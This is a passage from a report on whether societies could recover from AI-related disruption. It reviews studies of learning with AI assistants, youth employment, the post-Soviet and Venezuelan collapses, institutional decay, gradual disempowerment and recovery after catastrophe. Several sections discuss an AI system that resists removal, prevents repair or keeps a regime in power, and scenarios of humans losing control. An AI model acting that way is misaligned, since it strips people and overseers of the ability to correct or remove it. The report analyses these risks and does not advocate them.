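| Repeatedly asked it to find or check errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
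| Asked a few questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 12 people in the bottom three rows averaged about 69%, much the same as people without AI. But they chose their own way of working, and more curious programmers might learn more with any tool.

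The experiment supports the claim that people can fail to learn a new skill while AI helps them do the work. It lasted about an hour, and nobody retook the quiz later, so the AI group might have caught up after a little more practice. Participants also received a flat fee and were told to work fast, which gave them little reason to learn. But the assistant was a 2024 model that answered questions in a chat window. Newer coding agents do far more on their own, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from using them.

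A better-known experiment provides weaker evidence. Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, had 54 people write essays over four months with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools, while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT group had the weakest connections between brain regions and struggled to quote their own essays. Eighteen participants returned for a final session and switched conditions. Those who now wrote without ChatGPT still showed reduced connectivity, which Kosmyna and colleagues interpreted as a sign of "cognitive debt".

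Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on*, calculate that the study by Kosmyna and colleagues needed about 159 people for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Even the more usual 80% chance would require about 100, nearly twice the actual number. Kosmyna and colleagues also ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on pairs of electrodes without explaining how they chose them, and it is unclear how fully they corrected for chance results. People who used a search engine could quote their essays about as well as people with no tools, so relying on a tool doesn't by itself seem to make quoting harder. People also remember less of a text they did not write. The results fit the idea that people engage less with an essay when a chatbot writes much of it, but they are poor evidence that anyone became worse at writing.

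### Larger samples and longer records

In a newer experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with help available on request, then alone again. Those who had asked for help did worse in the last round, and people asked more often when help was cheap. Participants chose whether to ask, so those who did may have done worse partly because they already needed more help.

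Practice records cover years of learning, though they can't isolate the effect of AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) tracks 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records showed stronger signs of letting AI do the exercises generally improved more slowly. This pattern did not appear among users linked to teams for two leading international contests. Those contests ban AI, so they probably select people who use it to practise better instead of practising less.

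*PAUSE* (2026) describes the longest record, an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a computer tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on problems that AI could solve. They also did worse on later supervised tests of what they remembered. The fall in study time suggests that effort responds to AI, as Acemoglu and colleagues assume, but it doesn't show that the response is strong enough to create the trap in their model.

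*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) concludes from experiments that AI often improves people's immediate performance while their later ability to work without it stays flat or falls. It does not claim that the evidence proves a loss of learning across society. Experiments measure learning in small groups, whereas AI companies' usage data cover millions of people but do not show what they learned.

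### When AI helps people learn

The effect of AI on learning can depend on how the assistant is designed. In 2023, Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students either ordinary textbook practice or one of two AI assistants for mathematics. Students with a standard chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems correctly than students without AI, but scored 17% lower on an exam taken without AI. The other assistant withheld the answers and gave hints that teachers had helped to write. Its users did even better in practice, and scored about the same on the exam as students who had never had an assistant.

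Some studies from the same period found clear gains in learning. Kestin and colleagues built an AI tutor for a Harvard physics course that led students through problems step by step. In an experiment, 194 students learned about twice as much from the tutor as from a class with group exercises, and in less time. The experiment covered only two lessons and tested students immediately after each. In Nigeria, a six-week after-school programme using AI in 2024 raised test scores by about 0.3 standard deviations, but the comparison group received no extra lessons, so part of the gain may come from the additional teaching time.

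Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021 and found that the quality of play had barely changed for decades. It improved markedly after the program AlphaGo beat a world champion in 2016, because players studied the new strategies. Like the programming contests, professional Go requires people to perform without AI, so players have a strong reason to learn from AI instead of just using it.

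If AI can teach, a society could use it to restore skills people had let lapse, which makes a permanent loss less likely. It could not do this if the AI itself had stopped working during the disruption.

### How quickly skills return with practice

Budzyń and colleagues did not test whether extra practice would restore the Polish doctors' detection rate, and Shen and Tamkin did not retrain their programmers. Older research on memory and automation gives some idea of what to expect.

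In 1885 the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus reported that a month after learning lists of meaningless syllables, he had forgotten most of them but could relearn them in about a fifth less time than he had first needed. People retain useful knowledge much better. In 1984 Harry Bahrick tested 733 people who had studied Spanish up to 50 years earlier. Their knowledge declined for the first three to six years after their courses and then stayed fairly stable for decades, and those who had learned more also kept more.

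Automation seems to affect some skills more than others. In 2014 Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a simulator and turned off much of the automation. The pilots still flew by hand fairly well, though many rarely practised it. They had more trouble deciding what to do next and keeping track of their position without the map display. If other professions are similar, experts who have supervised AI for years might keep their routine techniques but lose some of the judgement they need when the AI fails.

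People who once had a skill can usually regain it faster than a beginner can learn it, but this advantage lasts only as long as those people are alive and available. A generation that never learned the skill would have to start as beginners, so failed learning is a greater long-term danger than a temporary drop in experts' performance.

### Contributions to Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

Programmers ask and answer questions publicly on the website Stack Overflow. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) found that activity there fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and to mathematics forums, where it was less useful. Experienced and inexperienced users cut back to a similar extent. Post quality, as judged by other users' votes, didn't change significantly, so ChatGPT was probably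 replacing more than trivial questions.

The site's decline has since become much steeper. Users asked more than 200,000 questions a month at its peak around 2014, but only a few thousand a month by the end of 2025. AI can't have caused all of this decline, because the number of questions had been falling for years before ChatGPT. Many common questions already had answers, and strict moderation discouraged newcomers. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) also found no comparable early fall in programming communities on Reddit, where members have stronger social ties.

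Wikipedia has changed less. Reeves and colleagues (2024) compared languages from countries with and without access to ChatGPT and found little evidence of an effect on editing. Lyu and colleagues (2025) compared individual articles and found that editing and readership fell more for new, popular articles whose content ChatGPT could reproduce than for other articles. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that human page views had fallen by about 8% in a year, and warned that fewer visitors could eventually mean fewer volunteers.

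A drop in contributions doesn't prove that people know less, since the old answers remain online and a programmer who gets a solution from AI still has a working program. But people are publicly documenting fewer new problems, and those records help general knowledge keep up with change. Some of the missing material now exists only in private conversations with AI, which AI companies may be able to use but other people can't read. So far this is a loss of shared records, and people could resume posting if they had a reason to.

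### Entry-level jobs in occupations exposed to AI

Many skills are hard to learn without first getting a job that uses them. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for American employers. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that appear in the data continuously from January 2021 to June 2026.

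They found no sign of widespread job losses from AI. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while it grew by about 10% for the same age group in other occupations. The exposed group is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace:

1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.19.

About half of the gap is growth that exposed occupations missed, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of these jobs disappeared. The gap was 15% in data up to July 2025 and has widened since. It comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, and experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment has fallen most in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and is flat or growing where they mostly use it to support their own work.

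Critics responded to the first version of these results in 2025 with other explanations. Fortune (2026) reported that Google economists blamed higher interest rates. Higher rates discourage hiring by making borrowing more expensive, and the US central bank began raising them in March 2022, several months before ChatGPT appeared. However, the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked, and it remains after Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for occupations' sensitivity to interest rates. It also remains when they exclude technology companies and computer occupations, or account for remote work.

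Other objections are harder to dismiss. Some differences between the occupations began before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic, although exposed occupations had roughly returned to their pre-pandemic relative position by November 2022. The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for education. This could be because graduates face a weak job market for reasons unrelated to AI, or because AI is especially good at what they learn in college. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data, which overrepresent large firms and occupations exposed to AI.

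SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain, starting in 2022. That is surprisingly early for an effect of ChatGPT, which came out at the end of November 2022. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found that AI chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or working hours in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Their study does not measure skill, but it is still the best available evidence that young people are getting fewer chances to learn in these occupations.

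### From fewer juniors to fewer experts

A shortage of experts would take a long time to appear. Suppose people work in a profession for 40 years and become experts after ten. If employers permanently hire 19% fewer juniors, and nobody joins mid-career, the number of experts stays the same for a decade and then falls slowly. Halting all hiring for ten years would reduce the number of experts more, but only temporarily.

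| Years after the change | Experts if hiring stays 19% lower | Experts if hiring stops for ten years, then resumes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | No change | No change |
| 20 | −6% | −33% |
| 30 | −13% | −33% |
| 40 | −19% | −33% |
| 50 | −19% | No change |

In both cases, most experts remain and can teach. Hiring would have to stop for 40 years before the last of them retired. The danger is greater in very small fields, where a handful of employers could end all training without meaning to. Teaching may also get worse if the best experts stop taking juniors, as in Ide's model.

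The number of people training in a field can recover after a steep drop. After the oil price collapsed in the 1980s, the number of American students of petroleum engineering fell by more than four-fifths. Oil companies later worried about a missing generation of engineers, but student numbers had returned to their earlier peak by the mid-2010s. High oil prices had brought back well-paid jobs, and universities still had people to teach the subject.

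A shortage of experts caused by AI might not correct itself this way. Oil companies raised pay because they needed engineers, but an employer with reliable AI might not notice that experts were becoming scarce. Pay would then rise only after the AI had failed, and new experts would take another ten years to train.

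## State failure, weakened institutions and loss of human control

Petroleum engineering attracted students again because employers could promise good salaries and graduates could trust them to pay. Where laws, money and public administration break down, a shortage of engineers may not attract new students. Such breakdowns in the post-Soviet countries and Venezuela reduced output as much as severe wars do, though in most of these countries the buildings and machines were still standing.

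### The post-Soviet collapse

Communist governments in Eastern Europe began to fall in 1989, and the Soviet Union split into 15 countries in 1991. Aslund (2001) reports that recorded declines in GDP ranged from 13% in the Czech Republic to 77% in Georgia. The figures for Russia and Ukraine below come from Global Issues' *Post-Soviet Russian economic collapse* (2017), and the recovery dates are approximate.

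| Country | Recorded fall in GDP | Return to the 1989 level |
|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic | 13% | Around 2000 |
| Poland | About 18% | 1996 |
| Russia | 45% | Around 2007 |
| Ukraine | Nearly two-thirds | Not by 2021 |
| Georgia | 77% | Early 2020s |

The recession lasted two years in Poland and ten in Moldova. In several countries that had fought wars, including Georgia and Tajikistan, GDP in 2000 was still only 30–50% of its earlier level.

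The output figures probably exaggerate what people lost when communism collapsed. Communist factory managers overstated production to meet their targets, while the private firms that came later understated it to avoid tax. Some of the lost output was also nearly worthless, such as goods nobody would have chosen to buy. *The Myth of Output Collapse after Communism* (2000) concludes that economic welfare fell far less than output. Even so, Russia's annual death rate rose from about 1% of the population in the 1980s to over 1.5% in 1994, which meant more than 700,000 extra deaths a year. Researchers disagree about how much of that rise the economic collapse caused.

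Popov (2007) gives two main reasons for the falls in output after communism. The first is that communist planning had left countries with too many arms plants and with factories that depended on cheap energy. These closed or shrank when prices changed, much as Western industries did after the oil price rises of the 1970s. This problem was worse in the former Soviet Union than in Eastern Europe. The second is that state institutions collapsed in the former Soviet Union, which Popov thinks made the recessions there unusually deep and long. An article from the news agency Inter Press Service adds poor economic policy as a third cause and reports that the speed of market reform explained little once researchers had allowed for countries' starting conditions.

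Uzbekistan fits this account. It reformed slowly, kept its administration largely intact and lost only about a fifth of its output. But there are fewer than 30 countries to compare, and those with the weakest governments were often also at war. Falling output also weakens governments by cutting tax revenue, so the slump caused some of the institutional collapse.

A comparison with the Second World War also suggests that institutions mattered. According to UNU-WIDER, a United Nations research institute, Soviet output had returned to its 1940 level by 1948, after a war that killed more than 20 million Soviet citizens and destroyed much of the country's industry. After the Soviet collapse, which directly destroyed very little, Russia took about 18 years to regain its 1989 level of output. Soviet statistics are unreliable, but the difference in recovery time is large.

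### How output falls when the rules fail

Economists use "institutions" to mean the rules and shared expectations that govern how people deal with one another, such as contract law, money and the norm that officials refuse bribes. Courts, banks and ministries are organisations that apply those rules. An institution can fail while the organisation survives, as when a court still hears cases but its judges sell verdicts.

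In 1997 the economists Olivier Blanchard and Michael Kremer used this idea to explain part of the post-Soviet collapse. Central planners had forced factories to supply one another. When the planners lost their power, there were no reliable contracts to replace them, and some suppliers sold to other buyers instead. As a simplified example, suppose that a tractor needs parts from ten suppliers, each of which delivers with probability *p*. The share of tractors that the plant can finish is then

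*p*¹⁰.

If a tractor plant depends on ten suppliers and each delivers 99% of the time, the plant finishes about 90% of its tractors. If each delivers 90% of the time, the plant finishes only about 35%, although every supplier still has its workers and machines. Output of a product with two suppliers would fall only to 81%, so complex goods suffer most. Many Russian firms responded to unreliable deliveries by bartering with partners they knew, and in 1998 barter made up about half of industrial sales.

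Output lost in this way can return quickly, because nobody has to rebuild anything. Russian GDP grew by nearly 7% a year from 1998 to 2007. At 2% a year, regaining the 45% of output Russia had lost would have taken 30 years. A cheaper rouble and rising oil prices helped, so better institutions don't explain all of the growth. But the longer institutions fail, the more capacity disappears, as machines rust and skilled people emigrate.

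### Venezuela since 2013

ECLAC's *Preliminary Overview of the Economies of Latin America and the Caribbean* (2020) estimated that Venezuelan GDP fell by 63.4% between 2013 and 2019 and by another 30% in 2020, which together imply a fall of about 74%. The same government was in power throughout, and Economics Observatory's *Why did Venezuela's economy collapse?* describes the fall in living standards as the largest ever outside war, revolution or the collapse of a state.

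Oil brought in more than 90% of Venezuela's export income, and the Korbel School at the University of Denver calculates that oil revenue fell by 93% between 2012 and 2020. The country could then no longer pay for the imports its economy needed.

Economists disagree more about why Venezuela's economy collapsed. Many blame price controls, nationalisation and mismanagement of the state oil company, which had dismissed about 18,000 employees after a strike in 2002–03. The economist Francisco Rodríguez, in *Scorched Earth Politics and Venezuela's Collapse* (2024), attributes 56% of the fall in income per person to the loss of access to world trade and finance. He estimates that income would have fallen by 32% instead of 71% if the country had kept that access. He thinks the tactics politicians used against their rivals did enormous economic damage.

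The timing does not settle the dispute. Puente and Rodríguez (2020) find that Venezuela had lost 49% of its GDP by 2018, before the United States imposed its main oil sanctions in January 2019. But American financial sanctions had begun in 2017, and many lenders had withdrawn even earlier.

Venezuela's GDP would have to almost quadruple from its 2020 level to return to its 2013 level, which would take about 28 years at 5% annual growth. Nearly eight million people have left, so the country has also lost much of its workforce. If AI damaged a country's institutions as badly as Venezuela's have been damaged, output could fall by half or more even if every power station and factory still worked.

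### AI in courts, universities and newsrooms

Hartzog and Silbey (2025), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, argue that AI will damage institutions from within. They are law professors who are concerned with democracy more than output. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Institutions last only if their members pass on expertise, can question decisions and share a purpose.
2. AI systems weaken all of these when people use them as intended. Staff hand skilled work to software, decisions no longer go through people who might object, and colleagues deal with one another less.
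3. Organisations will adopt AI widely, without rules strict enough to prevent the harm.
4. Civic institutions will therefore decay and probably collapse.

Some evidence supports the second premise. The experiments described earlier show that people can fail to learn while AI does their work, though none followed a whole organisation. The closest evidence on decisions comes from older automation. From 2015, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used a crude income calculation to demand money from more than 400,000 welfare recipients, with little checking by staff. Many of the debts had no legal basis. The evidence on isolation is weaker. In a four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT, people who used a chatbot more each day were lonelier, but they chose how much to use it, so heavier use may not have caused the loneliness.

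The step from decay to collapse is the weakest part of the argument. Robodebt showed automation damaging one Australian institution, but courts and journalists helped to end the scheme within about four years, and the government repaid the money. Hartzog and Silbey themselves cite an institution that adapted successfully. The March of Dimes, an American charity, turned to preventing birth defects after a vaccine had largely defeated polio. Munger, in *Saving Academics from Themselves*, expects universities to survive AI in a form that academics may dislike.

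Andrew Perlman, a law school dean, objects that Hartzog and Silbey compare AI with idealised institutions. Someone who can't afford a lawyer has to choose between imperfect AI and no help. Paul Horwitz, who reviewed the exchange for the legal journal Jotwell, largely sides with Hartzog and Silbey but thinks that institutions' own leaders had been weakening them for years before AI arrived. That makes it hard to tell how much of any further decline AI causes.

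### Small harms that add up

Institutions could also fail together after a long series of smaller harms. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) illustrates this with an imaginary world in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have destroyed trust in public information, and governments watch their citizens constantly. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, false stories turn people against those trying to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

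Kasirzadeh's argument depends on four claims: AI causes many separate harms, these harms make one another worse, together they leave society less able to correct problems, and eventually a shock that society could once have absorbed causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Good evidence shows that AI can cause several of the individual harms, including fraud and intrusive surveillance. Financial crises and blackouts show that failures can spread through connected systems. But no data show AI harms combining on anything like this scale, and she calls for simulations to test the idea.

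Gradual weakening of institutions could still let damage accumulate. In the earlier example of infrastructure repairs, four crews could keep up with six failures a year. If distrust, unpaid wages or political conflict reduced the crews' work by more than a quarter, they would fall behind, even if the failures became no larger or more frequent.

The last claim, that the collapse would be unrecoverable, has the least support. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic spread quickly and disrupted supply chains everywhere, but world output fell by only about 3% in 2020 and was above its 2019 level the next year. Connections between countries can also help them recover, because vaccines, loans and spare parts can reach the places that need them.

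### States that no longer need their citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without a collapse. It argues that governments and markets serve people fairly well partly because states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and firms need workers and customers. If AI can fill most of these roles more cheaply, ordinary people lose much of their influence, even if they can still vote.

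| Step in the argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Dependence on people makes states and markets serve them | Some historical support, but disputed |
| AI replaces people in most important roles | True of some tasks; the full claim is a forecast |
| Voting and spending then have less influence | Partial parallels in states that live on oil income |
| Lost influence in one area spreads to others | Many examples, such as companies that lobby governments |
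| People can't reverse the process | No direct evidence |

The main historical parallel is the rentier state, which relies on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its citizens. Such a government can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and it has less reason to listen to anyone else. Some studies find that oil makes democracy less likely, while others find little effect once they follow each country over time. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, but it had been one for decades before its first large oil discovery.

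Soldiers can stop a seizure of power by refusing orders. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners attempted a coup and planned to storm the Russian parliament, but special forces commanders refused to attack and the coup failed. Kulveit and colleagues point out that automated forces would remove this check. AI surveillance could also help a government stop protests before they grow.

The usual remedies have drawbacks too. Government payments could support people who lose their jobs to AI, as the models of job displacement suggest, but those people would then rely on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from the economy to politics. A country that limited AI on its own could also become poorer or militarily weaker than its rivals, so Kulveit and colleagues argue that effective limits would need international agreement.

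### Control and output can move in opposite directions

In a milder version of gradual disempowerment, GDP grows quickly and most people are comfortable, but they no longer decide much about what the economy produces. If output rose tenfold while the share people control fell from nearly all of it to 20%, they would have twice the resources they have now and very little say over the other 80%. With a 5% share, they would have half of today's resources in a far richer economy, and competition from AI companies for land and energy could make even basic goods hard to afford.

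In Poland, output fell sharply in 1990 and 1991 just as citizens were gaining more control over their government than they had had for four decades. GDP figures reflected the fall in output but not the gain in control. GDP could also grow rapidly in an AI economy while people lost control, so Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking other measures, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. Nobody yet has a standard way of measuring human influence over a whole society.

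### When the cause of the damage persists

Repair can begin once a recession or war ends, although part of the cause sometimes remains, as with the unexploded bombs in Laos. An AI system that resisted removal, or a government that AI kept in power, would be harder to deal with because it could prevent repair. No AI system has held power over a country, so the argument has to rely on what usually brings governments down.

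Dictators age and die, soldiers change sides, crowds fill the streets, and foreign enemies invade. AI could weaken some of these threats without removing them all. If the chance of losing power in any year is *q*, the chance that a regime survives for *t* years is

(1 − *q*)^*t*.

| Chance of losing power each year | Still in power after 50 years | Still in power after 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | Under 1% |
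| 1% | 61% | Under 1% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 61% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |

Cutting a regime's annual chance of falling from 5% to 0.1% would make it last for many lifetimes, but it would still eventually fall. For a loss of control to be permanent, that chance must reach zero or keep shrinking fast enough that the regime might never fall, or the regime must do irreversible damage before it falls. Nobody living under it could tell a very small chance from none, just as statisticians struggle to distinguish a slow recovery from a permanent loss.

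An AI-supported regime would have its own weaknesses. It would need electricity, repairs and advanced chips, whose supply currently depends on specialised companies in several countries. Rivals could cut off that supply unless the regime controlled the whole chain or had machines that could maintain it. Its rulers would also have to trust an AI that might be as dangerous to them as a disloyal general.

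### Resistance, rivals and outside help

People would probably resist long before they lost all influence. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for considering feedback that worsens the problem but not feedback that slows it. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811–12, and Hollywood writers won limits on AI after a strike in 2023. The professionals AI now threatens may be better placed to organise than the textile workers were.

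This is a strong objection to any scenario in which people passively lose control. But strikes work because employers need the strikers, and AI might remove that need, so resistance is more likely to succeed if it comes early. Resistance could also do harm, since Jedlička expects that AI's supporters and opponents might form hostile blocs. Venezuela shows how much an economy can suffer when rival politicians put defeating each other first.

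Competition between countries could reduce or increase the risk of losing human control. Jedlička argues that AI will spread at different speeds and with different results in the United States, the European Union and China because their institutions are so different, which makes a single worldwide loss of control less likely. A country that kept people in charge could be a model for others and a refuge for their citizens. But competition also gives each government a reason to hand decisions to AI before its rivals do, particularly in war.

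Handing work to AI does not by itself mean losing control permanently. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people may keep the right to decide, the ability to replace the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. How quickly people correct a system may depend on whether they believe it is wrong. Between 1999 and 2015, courts in Britain convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in local post offices, using evidence from a faulty accounting system called Horizon. The organisations that relied on Horizon resisted correction for years, although the software had no power to do so, and Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions only in 2024.

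Outsiders have sometimes helped to rebuild failed states. Liberia's output fell by around 90% during its civil war, which began in 1989. United Nations peacekeepers stayed from 2003 to 2018, and in 2018 power passed peacefully from one elected president to another for the first time in over 70 years, but average income was still well below its prewar level. In Afghanistan, the government collapsed in 2021 despite two decades of foreign troops and aid. Outside help can fail even when it is generous, and it requires other countries to have working governments that their own people still control.

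## What separates recoverable from unrecoverable collapse

Liberia and Afghanistan could at least get help from abroad. After a worldwide collapse, survivors would have to rebuild with what the disaster left. They would need enough people, food, usable knowledge, accessible energy and materials, a tolerable environment, and an end to whatever had caused the collapse. Lacking even one of these for long enough could prevent recovery, but most have substitutes that a disaster would also have to remove.

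| Condition | What would have to be lost | How completely |
|---|---|---|
| People | Nearly everyone | All but some thousands for likely extinction; nobody knows the minimum for rebuilding industry |
| Food | Farming, and industrial ways of making food | Both, almost everywhere, for longer than stocks last |
| Usable knowledge | Books and files, or the people able to use them | In every surviving group |
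| Energy and materials | Coal within reach of simple tools, substitutes such as wood and water power, and scrap metal | In every region with enough people to use them |
| Tolerable environment | A climate that allows farming | In almost every region, for many generations |
| End of the harm | The ability to stop the cause or escape it | Everywhere, for as long as people try to rebuild |

### How much would have to be lost

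The researcher Luisa Rodriguez estimates that repopulating the Earth would take at least 100 to 1,000 people. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not at between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, so a disaster would have to kill at least 99.999% of people to reach that point.

Part of her reasoning is that survivors would live in many separate groups. Suppose that 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and that each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that every group dies out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 and the same pessimistic odds for each, the chance is 45%.

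Having many separate groups greatly reduces the risk of extinction only if the groups would fail largely independently. If there is a 5% chance that a single cause destroys every group, the risk of extinction is at least 5%, however many groups there are. A drought or a local war would not destroy them all, but an engineered disease might, and so might an AI system that kept preventing repair.

Industry needs far more people than survival does. England had about six million people when it began to industrialise, and it traded with much of the world.

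Food production is hard to eliminate because farming and industry can partly replace each other. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (Richards, 2025) considers what would happen if every crop in the United States died at once while industry survived. Even in September, when food stocks are lowest, strict rationing could make them last 21 to 22 months. In that time, the country might build enough factories to feed everyone on bacteria grown on natural gas. The factories would cost about $530 billion and use about 16% of American gas production and 6% of electricity. The schedule leaves little room for error, and current versions of this food don't provide complete nutrition.

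In the opposite case, industry stops but farmland remains. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) cites work suggesting that even pre-industrial yields of about 1.3 dry tonnes per hectare could feed the world, if people could solve the transport problem described earlier.

Written knowledge would probably survive almost any disaster. The world has about 2.6 million libraries, and tens of thousands of them are in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Using the books may be harder than preserving them. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) discusses "recovery kits", collections of essential knowledge that people could store for survivors. Later generations might not know that the kits existed or be able to interpret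 them, and even a clear manual can't fully replace practical skill. People can also lose techniques they still need. In 1912 the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers described Pacific islanders who had lost the ability to build seagoing canoes.

The environment would have to stay hostile for a long time to prevent recovery. A nuclear winter would probably pass within about a decade, whereas warming from carbon dioxide lasts for thousands of years. Even then, a few regions suitable for farming could support millions of people.

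A disaster could damage several of these conditions together. Sienicki and Sienicki note that the same institutions and infrastructure may help a society both prevent an AI catastrophe and recover from one. A society whose institutions were too weak to stop the disaster might therefore also be bad at rebuilding.

### A threshold in numbers

The threshold described at the start of the report is easier to picture with an equation. Let *K* be a society's capacity as a share of normal, and suppose that it changes each decade at the rate

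0.5*K*(*K*/0.2 − 1)(1 − *K*).

This is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the 0.5 or the 0.2. The last bracket slows growth as capacity approaches its normal level. When capacity is below 20% of normal, the middle bracket is negative, so capacity shrinks.

| Capacity after the disaster | Initial change per decade | Later course |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | +5.3 percentage points | Reaches 90% after about 36 years |
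| 21% | +0.4 points | Reaches 90% after about 87 years |
| 19% | −0.4 points | Falls to 5% after about 94 years |
| 15% | −1.6 points | Falls to 5% after about 49 years |

A society that starts at 21% of capacity recovers, while one that starts at 19% declines. Capacity changes so slowly near the threshold that, for the first decade or two, people in either society would struggle to tell whether they were recovering. A small amount of help would also matter most near the threshold. Two extra percentage points of capacity would rescue the society at 19% but would leave the one at 15% in decline.

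Real economies may not have such thresholds. In 2014 the economists Aart Kraay and David McKenzie reviewed the evidence on poverty traps of the kind discussed for Vietnam. They found that truly stagnant incomes are rare and that most poor countries have grown over the long run.

Their review also weakens some common explanations for poverty traps. One is that poor people eat too little to work productively, but in many poor places the calories needed for a day's work cost only a small part of a day's wage. Another is that starting a business takes more money than poor people can save, but many start very small businesses and expand them gradually. The evidence was better for traps in remote regions, where people might escape by moving.

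Balboni and colleagues later found a clearer threshold among individual households. They followed poor families in rural Bangladesh after a charity had given many of them livestock. Families whose total assets then exceeded a certain level tended to keep accumulating assets, while those still below it tended to lose them.

This evidence suggests that national poverty traps are uncommon at the incomes of today's poor countries. It can't rule out a trap at much lower incomes, because even the poorest countries in Kraay and McKenzie's review could import medicines, engines and improved seeds.

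The pre-industrial world may be the best example of a trap in which no outside help was available. For thousands of years, better farming mostly led to larger populations, and living standards rose little. People eventually escaped, so the trap was not permanent.

### The optimistic case

Rodriguez expects survivors to have a "grace period" of a year to a decade, during which they could live on leftover supplies while learning to farm. In a separate rough draft from 2019–20, she estimated that if their descendants went back to hunting and gathering, they would have a 97% to 99.99% chance of regaining modern technology.

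She first estimated how long industrialisation would take if history started again. Her best guess was 10,000 years and her pessimistic one 90,000. She then estimated how much faster survivors would progress because of what they inherited. Knowledge might speed them up by a factor of 1.1 to 2, and better health and faster population growth by 1.1 to 3. Surviving institutions and values might contribute a factor of 5 to 10, which she called very speculative. Altogether, she estimated that recovery would be about 3 to 90 times as fast as the first industrialisation and take between 100 and 33,000 years. Without the factor for institutions and values, it would be about 0.5 to 9 times as fast, so survivors could take longer than their ancestors did.

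Finally, she asked whether a natural disaster would kill everyone during the wait. By her estimate, humans and their closest extinct relatives have survived natural threats for about 870,000 years, so she used an annual risk of 1 in 870,000. The risk is negligible over a few centuries and reaches a few per cent over 33,000 years.

The high probability of recovery follows largely from this last step. The calculation assumes that people will eventually rebuild unless something kills them all first, so it leaves out the possibility that survivors get permanently stuck, which is the main point in dispute. When she released the draft, Rodriguez warned that parts of it were probably substantially wrong. She had also come to think stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme warming might make farming difficult for a very long time.

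The philosopher William MacAskill is also optimistic in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). A summary of his chapter on collapse by the video channel A Happier World describes a hypothetical disaster that kills 99% of people. The 80 million survivors would be about as many people as were alive in 2500 BC, but they would have machines, buildings and libraries, and probably some engineers, chemists and farmers. The summary concludes that they would probably industrialise again, perhaps after centuries, but gives no probability.

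This argument works better for common skills than for rare ones. If each person has a 1% chance of surviving, a profession with 5,000 members keeps about 50 of them, scattered around the world. A speciality with only 50 practitioners has about a 60% chance of losing them all. Survivors could probably farm and repair simple engines long before they could make advanced chips.

### The worried case

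In a comment on A Happier World's summary, Haydn Belfield, who contributed a chapter on recovery to *How Worlds Collapse*, called unrecoverable collapse unlikely but said that nobody could rule it out. He was more concerned about which ethical and political systems would dominate a recovered world. A society could regain all of today's technology under a government that used it much worse. Denkenberger and colleagues describe a related danger, in which a catastrophe leaves people with worse values and advanced AI later makes those values permanent. They add that losing industry would also delay such AI, perhaps long enough for those values to improve first.

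Luke Kemp, who studies past collapses, worries more about how far modern societies could fall. He thinks historians have relied too much on the accounts of the rich, who had the most to lose when empires fell, according to *The people's history of collapse*. Ordinary people sometimes did better, but regions that had specialised in one crop and traded for everything else could suffer badly when long-distance trade ended. Nearly every region now depends on trade like this. In a 2019 BBC article, he compared civilisation to a badly built ladder whose rungs drop away as people climb, so that a fall from high enough is fatal. Few people in rich countries could go back to farming by hand, and modern weapons could make the fighting after a collapse far more destructive.

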